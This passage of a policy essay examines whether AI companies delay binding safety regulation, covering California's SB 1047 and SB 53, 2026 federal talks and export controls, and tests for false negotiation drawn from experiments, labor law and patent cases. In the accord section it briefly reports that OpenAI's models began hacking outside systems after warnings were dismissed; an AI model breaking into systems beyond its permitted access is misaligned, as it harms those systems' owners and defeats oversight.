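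Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He then asked outside experts for advice, including the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar.

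Asking experts for a report can postpone a law for years, as it did with India's tobacco bill, but it did not in California. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025 while the experts were still working, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The group published its final report in June, the legislature passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

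Several things probably kept the consultation short. Wiener's bill was already before the legislature, so a late report would not have stopped it from advancing. The legislative session ended in September, which set a deadline. The group's leaders were academics and the head of a research institute, and did not represent companies that would save money from a delay.

Even so, the new law was much weaker. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the one he signed.

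| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, publish it with some details removed, and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
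| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | Not required |
| Reporting serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, if the model cost $100 million in computing power to train. That is ten times the maximum fine under SB 53. SB 53's main duties also started a year later than SB 1047's would have, but the public lost more from the weaker rules than from the delay.

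Newsom's stated objection does not explain these changes well. Most of SB 53's requirements also apply only to the largest developers, so the law still leaves out the smaller models he had worried about. The biggest change was that the law demanded less of the companies it covered. He may have thought a narrow scope mattered less in a lighter law, but the result is also what one would expect if the industry's objections to cost and liability had influenced him.

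Another weakness of the framework requirement is that it gives companies a reason to choose vague wording. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "may consider" has promised little that it could break. SB 53 limits this problem, but does not remove it, by listing topics that every framework must cover. Several platforms similarly reduced their promises on disinformation when they expected audits in Europe.

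The law makes the central promise from Seoul compulsory for the largest developers in California. Voluntary frameworks gave legislators a model for the law and evidence that companies could comply. This suggests that voluntary commitments can help produce laws as well as take their place, although a law based on existing practice is likely to require little more than companies already do.

### Where the companies stood

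The table shows the companies' different positions on the two bills and what they wanted from the EU. It draws on the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) and the companies' public statements.

| Company | EU rules for general-purpose models, 2022–23 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public position found | Sought changes, then cautiously supported it | Endorsed it before the final vote |
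| Google | Opposed classifying the models as high-risk | Opposed | No clear position of its own; trade associations it belongs to opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed strict duties and wanted exemptions for open models | Opposed | Called it a positive step after the signing |
| Microsoft | Wanted rules for applications, then only for the most capable models | No prominent public position | No prominent public position |
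| OpenAI | Opposed strict duties unless a model was adapted for a specific use | Opposed | Asked the governor to accept other commitments instead |
| xAI | No public position found | Musk supported it | No clear public position |

Anthropic supported SB 1047 after legislators had softened the bill, partly at the company's request. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". This was a stronger signal than a general call for regulation, because the bill carried penalties and was close to becoming law. Endorsing SB 53 was a smaller commitment for Anthropic, because it had published its own framework two years earlier and the fines were small.

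Musk's support is harder to interpret. His company, xAI, was competing with OpenAI and Google, and he may have expected the bill to slow them down. xAI also had a mixed record of keeping its own promises. It had signed the Seoul commitments but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's request on SB 53 came closest to forestalling. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company could then have met a binding state duty through an agreement it was free not to renew. OpenAI argued that this would avoid duplicate rules, which are a real burden for companies that operate in many places. The final law accepts federal standards in place of its own only for reporting safety incidents, and only if they are about as strict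 or stricter.

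## Talks on frontier AI in 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but there was still no federal law on the safety of frontier AI. Federal talks became urgent that spring because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use it against banks or power grids, so Anthropic shared it only with the US government and a small group of companies that maintain important software. The White House then reportedly stopped Anthropic from widening that group (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

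### Twelve days between two orders

In May, officials drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily show their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. A leaked copy included a clause stating that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing of new models (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the plan.

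The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned Trump that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called too. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

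Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated he would not oppose the order, but he then told Trump that voluntary review would work like licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Critics of voluntary commitments usually fear that a promise will take the place of a law.

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, shows that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The clause against licensing was unchanged from the leaked draft. Politico called the result "the AI industry's latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

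The government therefore lost 12 days to the postponement, and up to 60 days with each new model to the revision. The effect of the phone calls is less clear. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case he might have shortened the review anyway.

There was also a reasonable case for a shorter review. A company that waits 90 days releases its model later than a rival that refuses to take part. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months and that the government's testing center might not have kept up. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged these drawbacks but thought them worth accepting.

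In May, Musk and Zuckerberg were trying to stop a review that two of their main competitors supported, so anyone alleging delay has to specify which company they mean.

### Export controls behind a voluntary review

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

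Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

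By 27 June the government had restored some access and was choosing which companies received it. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let officials screen users of its own new model, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026) in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

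After June, a company that declined a voluntary review knew that the government could take its model off the market. In the earlier bargaining model, this means a breakdown in talks had become worse for the company, even though Congress was no closer to passing a law. OpenAI's agreement to screening is consistent with this, though the company was already restricting access to an earlier model.

But this pressure came without published rules, so a company could not know what conduct would protect it. Kahn had reported in May that the White House paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the UK government found it almost as capable as Mythos. When officials restrict one company more than a similar rival, companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, which does not necessarily make their models safer.

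### A regulator or a rating scheme

By August the administration was considering a national AI regulator. Zuckerberg raised concerns about it in a call with Trump during the week of 17 August, according to a Politico report summarized in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). One option was a body funded by the companies it oversaw, like FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms. The other was a voluntary rating scheme like the one film studios use.

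These industry-run options differ in how much power they would have over AI companies. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. An AI regulator with the same powers would impose binding rules, while a film-style rating scheme would not.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test models before release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) cites a CNN report that the discussions grew out of the July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

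Meanwhile, senators from both parties were working on a law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce a bill the following week. The draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But the senators disagreed over how far to go, and Trump still opposed regulation. The talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September, and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

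### What the White House accord asks

That same day, Trump had lunch with technology executives and signed the voluntary accord with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Musk of xAI. The table sets out the four layers of checks they agreed to, based on the wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Mascellino's (2026) summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

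| Layer | Task | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and make sure they do not break into other systems | The company |
| 2 | Check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems | An internal team |
| 3 | Assess independently whether the controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator working with the company |
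| 4 | Receive reports from the staff and auditors, and make sure the company acts on them | An independent committee of the company's board |

The outside audit improves on the 2023 White House commitments, but the accord does not name the auditors. None of its four layers requires a company to publish the results or send them to the government. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute objected that the companies wrote the principles and would hire the auditors themselves, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

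Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but in the United States those auditors follow standards backed by law, and a public board inspects their work. The AI companies agreed only to meet regularly and develop standards among themselves.

Recent events at OpenAI showed how much depends on a company's executives. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would hold back its latest model because testing had found safety risks. The next day, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed staff warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team like the one the accord requires could have raised the same warnings, but no outside authority could have made the executives heed them.

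Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but names no event or date that would start the process. The parties soon described the agreement differently. Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg also called it a start. The advertising industry's 2012 Do Not Track pledge was similarly ambiguous.

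The Senate talks had stalled before the signing, so the signing cannot have caused the stall. It may have made it easier for other politicians to put off legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" to reporters and did not commit to a bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). This is only weak evidence of forestalling, because Johnson had no bill that the accord could have displaced.

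### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to their models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

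Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call records several reasons:

- The bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges".
- A federal standard also had to deal with the growing number of different state laws.
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
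- Congress should not legislate hastily or "in a closed manner", and both parties should take part.

Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent by objecting. The procedure skips the usual debate and vote, and senators often use it to draw attention to a bill they expect someone to block. Cruz's refusal to pass a major law this way is therefore weak evidence about whether he wanted to delay regulation. His complaint about the board's powers was specific enough for Warner to answer with an amendment. His promise of another bill was weaker because he gave no date for it.

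Not all Republicans shared the objection. Senator Josh Hawley wrote the same day that the government should require testing before release. Warner's supporters doubted that companies would restrain themselves while preparing to sell shares. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies approaching the largest stock offerings in history would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits.

### Did every binding review come back voluntary?

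Before the accord, Constantin described a pattern in which binding reviews became voluntary after companies contacted the government. The table shows whether this pattern holds for the main federal proposals of 2026, including a House draft described in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

| Proposal | Binding at first? | What happened next |
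|---|---|---|
| Draft executive order, May | No | Trump signed a shorter voluntary review |
| House draft with audits of leading developers twice a year, June | Yes | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June | Yes | The government lifted them after 18 days |
| National regulator, August | Depends on the option | The administration had not created one when it signed the accord |
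| Bipartisan Senate draft, September | Yes | Talks stalled |
| Warner's bill, September | Yes | Cruz blocked immediate passage |

None of the binding proposals in the table was later replaced by a voluntary version. The best example for Constantin's claim is a less formal suggestion. Earlier in May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government would license AI models much as it approves drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him, and the draft order that Trump nearly signed was voluntary. Officials may have heard from companies before then, but the recorded rejection came from inside the White House.

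The administration adopted voluntary measures while most binding ones stalled, leaving the public with no general binding review. If companies had talked officials out of binding reviews, the result would have been the same, but limiting the companies' private access to officials would have helped. The stalled bills instead needed agreement on state laws, more votes and probably a president willing to sign them.

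### Amodei's proposals and the replies

On 30 November, two months after signing the accord, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what a federal law should contain:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
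4. A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government could block risky training, which would help it control the pace of development.

Amodei opposed a general pause. He argued that it was neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with the law.

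Anthropic voluntarily adopted some of what Amodei proposed. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. A company can sincerely support a longer wait that also binds its rivals, so the gap alone does not show that the proposal is insincere.

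The six-week delay would be a costly signal if Anthropic would otherwise have started sooner, but outsiders cannot easily check that. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests investors did not expect a heavy cost, although a single day's price is rough evidence.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using regulation to benefit itself. In October, he had complained more specifically about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks warned that this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley.

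He had a point, because a fixed threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. SB 53's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. But the lower figure is not unusual, since the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Congress could also let an agency raise the threshold over time without giving up the other requirements.

Sacks preferred to have courts discipline AI companies through product liability rather than create a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to judge each model. But courts usually act after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Amodei wanted both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second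 Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Some people who did not oppose regulation also suspected self-interest. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was already winning the race. A rule that slows every company could protect the leader, but only once the rule has passed.

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risks enough would take many years of slower development. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

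Microsoft, which had not signed the White House accord, also became more specific. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), the company wrote that government testing of the most advanced models before release should be mandatory. The document builds on Microsoft's 2023 statement asking for licensing.

### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Federal preemption of state AI laws was part of nearly every negotiation in Congress. In 2025, Republican lawmakers tried to block state AI regulation without enacting a federal safety law, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

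The House draft of June 2026 offered more in return. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws for three years while requiring the audits, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the suspension would have applied to laws about AI development.

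Federal preemption of state laws could give companies a reason to stop stalling. Complying with one national rule may be cheaper than complying with many state ones, so companies might accept binding duties in exchange for preemption. In the bargaining model, the prospect of preemption makes a deal today more valuable to companies relative to further talks.

If a federal law suspended state rules immediately but its audits started late, developers would face neither for a while. The EU's late technical standards show that such gaps can last more than a year. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal duty applied.

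Amodei wanted the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, leaving states free to go further. This makes it harder to reach a deal with legislators such as Cruz, who want a single standard. A dispute over preemption can hold up a law even when both sides want to pass one.

### Paris, the United Nations and the next Congress

Talks outside the United States also produced promises. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

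On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported. His call gives the talks a target date, but a framework would bind only the countries that accepted it, and Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that his administration would oppose global efforts to control AI. If countries miss the target date, they may face no more consequences than India did when its tobacco committee overran its four-month deadline.

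American voters changed the talks in Washington more directly by giving Democrats both houses of Congress in November, with control to pass in January 2027. People in the AI industry had spent heavily on both sides of the campaign debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including OpenAI's Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

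Such spending is better evidence of what donors want than a general call for regulation, though Brockman's money was his own, not OpenAI's. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It found little sign that AI decided races, except in some local contests, but concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

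Bills the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January, so work on them will have to start again. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship and with it much of his control over which AI bills advance. A company that wanted a light federal law with broad preemption therefore had a reason to settle before the end of 2026.

A company that wants no law can still hope for a veto from Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. Public opinion, including among Republicans, may make a veto harder. In a May poll for the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

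WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Committees could use the subpoenas to obtain company emails and plans during the talks, at a much earlier stage than the tobacco papers came out.

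## How delay can be recognised from behaviour

Officials can rarely read a company's emails during talks, so they have to judge it by its behaviour. To learn how much behaviour reveals, researchers need talks in which they already know who wants a deal. Glozman and colleagues created such talks in an experiment that compared sincere negotiators with false ones, who did not intend to reach a deal.

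### Nineteen companies and nineteen agencies

The researchers put 38 students of law, business and cognitive science into 19 pairs. In each pair, one student represented a high-tech company that wanted to expand a factory, and the other represented the government agency that had to approve the plan. The company asked for a $400 million grant and the freedom to hire workers from anywhere. The agency wanted to pay less and have the company hire locally. Over one week, each pair held three 20-minute sessions by instant message and could also exchange emails and extra messages.

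Ten of the companies scored best by reaching an agreement. The other nine learned that the agency's negotiator would soon retire and that the successor would be easier to deal with, so they scored higher if the third session ended without a deal. But they scored nothing if the agency broke off the talks and gave the permit to a competitor. The researchers did not suggest any tactics, and the agencies did not know that some companies wanted to avoid a deal.

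| Behavior | False negotiators | Sincere negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Reached an agreement | 22% | 90% |
| Made their first offer unprompted | 33% | 89% |
| Relevant statements, on average | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Invented constraints, on average | 3 | 0.4 |
| Used a representative without authority to sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Cooperative statements, on average | 5.44 | 2.20 |

A statement counted as relevant if it dealt with the grant, the hiring rule or a term that ended up in the agreement. An invented constraint was an obstacle, such as orders from the company's investors, that did not appear in the company's background information. Cooperative statements were general assurances like "I am interested in an agreement". The false negotiators made about ten cooperative statements for every fifteen relevant ones, while the sincere negotiators made about two.

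The false negotiators also took longer to reply (33 seconds on average, compared with 20 for the sincere negotiators) and to make their first offer (27 minutes, compared with 17). Three of them made an early offer, but with figures outside the permitted range. One asked for a grant of $500 million. Both groups started with similar grant requests, but by the end the false negotiators were requesting $333 million on average and the sincere ones $231 million.

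Agencies paired with a false negotiator asked for more contact between sessions. The false negotiators agreed to every request for an email exchange but to none for a live chat, probably because email let them control the pace.

One prediction was that false negotiators would cancel the second session to leave less time for a deal, but only one company in each group canceled. False negotiators may have thought canceling was too risky because the agency might walk out.

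### What the agencies noticed

The agencies did not detect the false negotiators. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how much the other side wanted to avoid any agreement, they gave false negotiators an average of 2.22 and sincere ones 2.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also saw no clear difference in how much the two groups had stalled for time.

The agencies did rate the false negotiators worse on all 14 scales that measured their feelings about the other side, finding them, for example, more frustrating and less professional. Glozman and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that people react to false negotiators without understanding their motives. But the scales overlap, because someone who is annoyed with a partner will probably give low marks on most of them. When the researchers combined the ratings into three broader scores, no difference was statistically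 significant. Hard bargaining is frustrating too, so an official's irritation is only a reason to look more closely at the record of the talks.

A written record helps because people miss things while negotiating. One agency negotiator dominated the conversation so much that she did not notice her partner keeping quiet and letting the time run out.

Kang ran a larger experiment, with 133 negotiations between buyers and sellers. Insincere buyers reached an agreement in 12% of cases and sincere buyers in 59%. Making sellers suspicious did not significantly change how often they reached an agreement. Insincere buyers asked 63 irrelevant questions, compared with 15 from sincere buyers, and deflected the conversation 11 times, compared with 3. Each group rambled at length about other subjects 51 times, so rambling is a poor sign of insincerity.

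The main weakness of the experiment with companies and agencies is that it had only 19 pairs, so one or two students behaving differently would have noticeably changed the results. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction and make it easier to find a significant one. Under the more common two-tailed test, the differences in the table would remain significant, but those in average reply time, the timing of the first offer and the final grant request would not.

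The students also communicated only in writing, without tone of voice or body language. Two of the signals would be harder to read in real talks. The researchers had written the background information, so they knew which constraints the students had invented, whereas an official can't easily tell whether a company's investors really would object. Companies routinely send lawyers and policy staff who cannot sign anything, so using a representative without authority would be much weaker evidence of delay.

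### How labor law identifies surface bargaining

US labor law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. An employer and a union must bargain in good faith, but neither has to make a concession. An employer that goes through the motions without trying to reach an agreement is guilty of *surface bargaining*. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides these cases, looks at an employer's whole course of conduct. The NLRB's *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984) lists seven kinds of behavior that suggest bad faith:

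- delaying tactics
- unreasonable demands
- changing terms that are under negotiation without the other side's agreement
- trying to bypass the union
- sending a negotiator without enough authority
- withdrawing points already agreed
- scheduling meetings arbitrarily

The case began when a hotel's union asked for a new contract in May 1983. The hotel agreed in principle to a proposal on unused sick leave but otherwise wanted to extend the old contract for a year. At one meeting its spokesman spoke for about 45 minutes on the state of the economy. In October the hotel offered a raise of 20 cents an hour, to start the following May. When the union complained that this changed nothing, the spokesman replied, "Well, that fulfills our obligation."

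An administrative judge found that the hotel did not seriously intend to reach common ground. The Board overruled the judge and called the hotel's conduct hard bargaining. It found none of the seven signs, and it counted in the hotel's favor that the hotel had attended 13 sessions, offered a raise, accepted the sick leave proposal in principle and previously reached a contract with the union.

The experiment suggests that the Board gave attendance too much weight. False negotiators attend meetings because they need the talks to continue, and the students canceled sessions no more often when they wanted to avoid a deal. The raise and the sick leave proposal are better evidence, because the union could have accepted them.

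Labor law also has a way to deal with invented constraints. An employer that says it cannot afford a raise may have to show the union its accounts. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1956 that if such an argument is important enough to make, "it is important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The hotel did not have to open its books, because the Board found that it had been unwilling to pay more but had never claimed to be unable. A company can therefore avoid the duty by never saying that it cannot pay.

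In another case, the NLRB found bad faith because an employer refused to discuss economic subjects until the parties had settled everything else. The false negotiators avoid the main issues in a similar way.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the law by changing working conditions that are still under negotiation, even if it has not shown bad faith overall. This means no one has to prove what the employer intended. Talks about technology rules usually have no equivalent rule, so a company can launch a product while it is still discussing that product with officials.

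Judging the whole course of conduct is slow, and experts can disagree about the result. George Washington University Hospital negotiated with a union from 2016 to 2018. According to Littler, a law firm that represents employers, the hospital received a petition against the union in October 2018, signed by most of the employees the union represented, and withdrew recognition the next morning. A judge found surface bargaining. A divided NLRB reversed that decision in 2021 but found bad faith in 2024. In June 2025, nearly seven years after the talks ended, a federal appeals court upheld the 2024 finding (Proskauer, *Hard Bargaining Gone Bad*, 2025).

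### A patent test that makes stalling expensive

Patent disputes are closer to regulatory talks, because one side can benefit while it delays an agreement. A 4G phone has to use techniques covered by thousands of patents, whose owners have promised to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. But a phone maker can use the techniques before agreeing on a price, and it may pay nothing until it signs a licence.

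The main European test comes from the CJEU's *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Huawei and ZTE had discussed a license for several months without completing an offer, while ZTE kept selling products that used Huawei's patent. The court set out what each side must do before a patent owner in a dominant market position can ask a judge to stop the sales:

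1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says it is willing to take a license on fair terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer that states the royalty and how to calculate it.
4. The user either accepts or promptly makes a specific counter-offer in writing.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security for its use of the patent, such as a bank guarantee or a deposit.

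The patent's user must respond in good faith, which rules out delaying tactics. Judges have to establish good faith from "objective factors". If the two sides still cannot agree, they can ask an independent third party to set the royalty without delay. The user may challenge the patent's validity during the talks and still be negotiating in good faith.

The required counter-offer addresses the same vagueness that Glozman and colleagues observed. But it would not have exposed every false negotiator in the experiment, because false negotiators could name a figure when the agency asked. The security is more useful because it removes much of the financial benefit of delay, whatever the user intends.

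This works only if the security is large enough. In *FRAND Objection III* (2026), the German Federal Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the security provided by HMD, a phone maker, was insufficient. HMD had put up €10,000 and added $1 million only after the appeal court hearing. The court also held that a user must remain willing to take a license throughout the talks and must provide security as soon as the owner rejects its counter-offer.

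How strictly courts should follow the five steps is still in dispute. According to JUVE Patent's *Federal Court of Justice confirms Munich ruling in VoiceAge vs HMD*, HMD and the European Commission wanted the CJEU to clarify whether the steps form a fixed sequence, but the German judges did not refer the question.

A Munich court went further on 5 February 2026, in a case about a data connection in cars. The defendants had paid the amount they offered and provided additional security. *Beyond Hold-Out*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that the court accepted this as "external" willingness but found that the defendants lacked "internal" willingness because their offer was far too low.

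The Munich court could compare the offer with prices in other licenses, although CMS thinks the range the court considered fair lacks an economic basis. Officials negotiating a new rule usually have no such prices. A very low offer can also come from a company that sincerely believes the other side is asking too much. Requiring security would therefore be easier to adapt to regulation than judging whether an offer is serious.

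### From one signal to a probability

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a signal points to false negotiation. It is the share of false negotiators who show the signal divided by the share of sincere negotiators who do. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains how doctors use the same calculation to interpret medical tests.

In the experiment, six of the nine false negotiators made their first offer only when the agency asked for it. Of the nine sincere negotiators whose first offers the researchers compared, only one did so. The likelihood ratio for waiting to be asked is therefore 6/9 divided by 1/9, or 6.

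Suppose an official thinks before the talks that there is a 30% chance the company is a false negotiator. The odds are then 0.30 to 0.70. If the company makes no offer until someone asks, the official multiplies the odds by 6 and converts the result back into a probability:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 6 \approx 2.57, \qquad \frac{2.57}{1 + 2.57} \approx 0.72.$$

The probability rises to about 72%. If the company does make an unprompted offer, the likelihood ratio is 3/9 divided by 8/9, or 0.375, and the probability falls to about 14%. Even at 72%, more than a quarter of the companies suspected on this basis would be sincere. This is enough to justify asking for written proposals by a fixed date, but not a public accusation.

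The answer also depends on the starting estimate. The same signal gives 40% if the official starts at 10%, and 86% if the official starts at 50%. Nobody has measured how common false negotiation is in talks about regulation, so the 30% is only an assumption. Parikh and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable starting estimates to see whether the conclusion changes.

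The ratio of 6 is very uncertain because it comes from 18 students. If one more sincere negotiator had waited for a request, the ratio would have been 3 and the final probability 56%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 40, which corresponds to a probability between 28% and 95%. The figures for representatives are even harder to use. No sincere negotiator sent a representative without authority, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero, which would wrongly treat that behavior as proof of false negotiation.

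A signal's value can also differ between kinds of negotiation. Failure to reach an agreement has a likelihood ratio of 7.8 in the experiment with agencies but only 2.1 in Kang's, where many sincere buyers also left without a deal. The first ratio would raise a 30% probability of insincerity to 77%, and the second would raise it to 48%.

Glozman and colleagues advise treating false negotiation as a "syndrome", in which no single sign is conclusive but several together are cause for concern. This is sensible, but an official can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the official notices that a company made no unprompted offer and that its first offer came late. If each signal had a ratio of 6 and the two were independent, the official could multiply the ratios to get 36, and the probability would reach 94%. But a company that waits for a request will usually also make its offer late,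 so the second signal may add almost nothing. In that case, the probability should stay near 72%.

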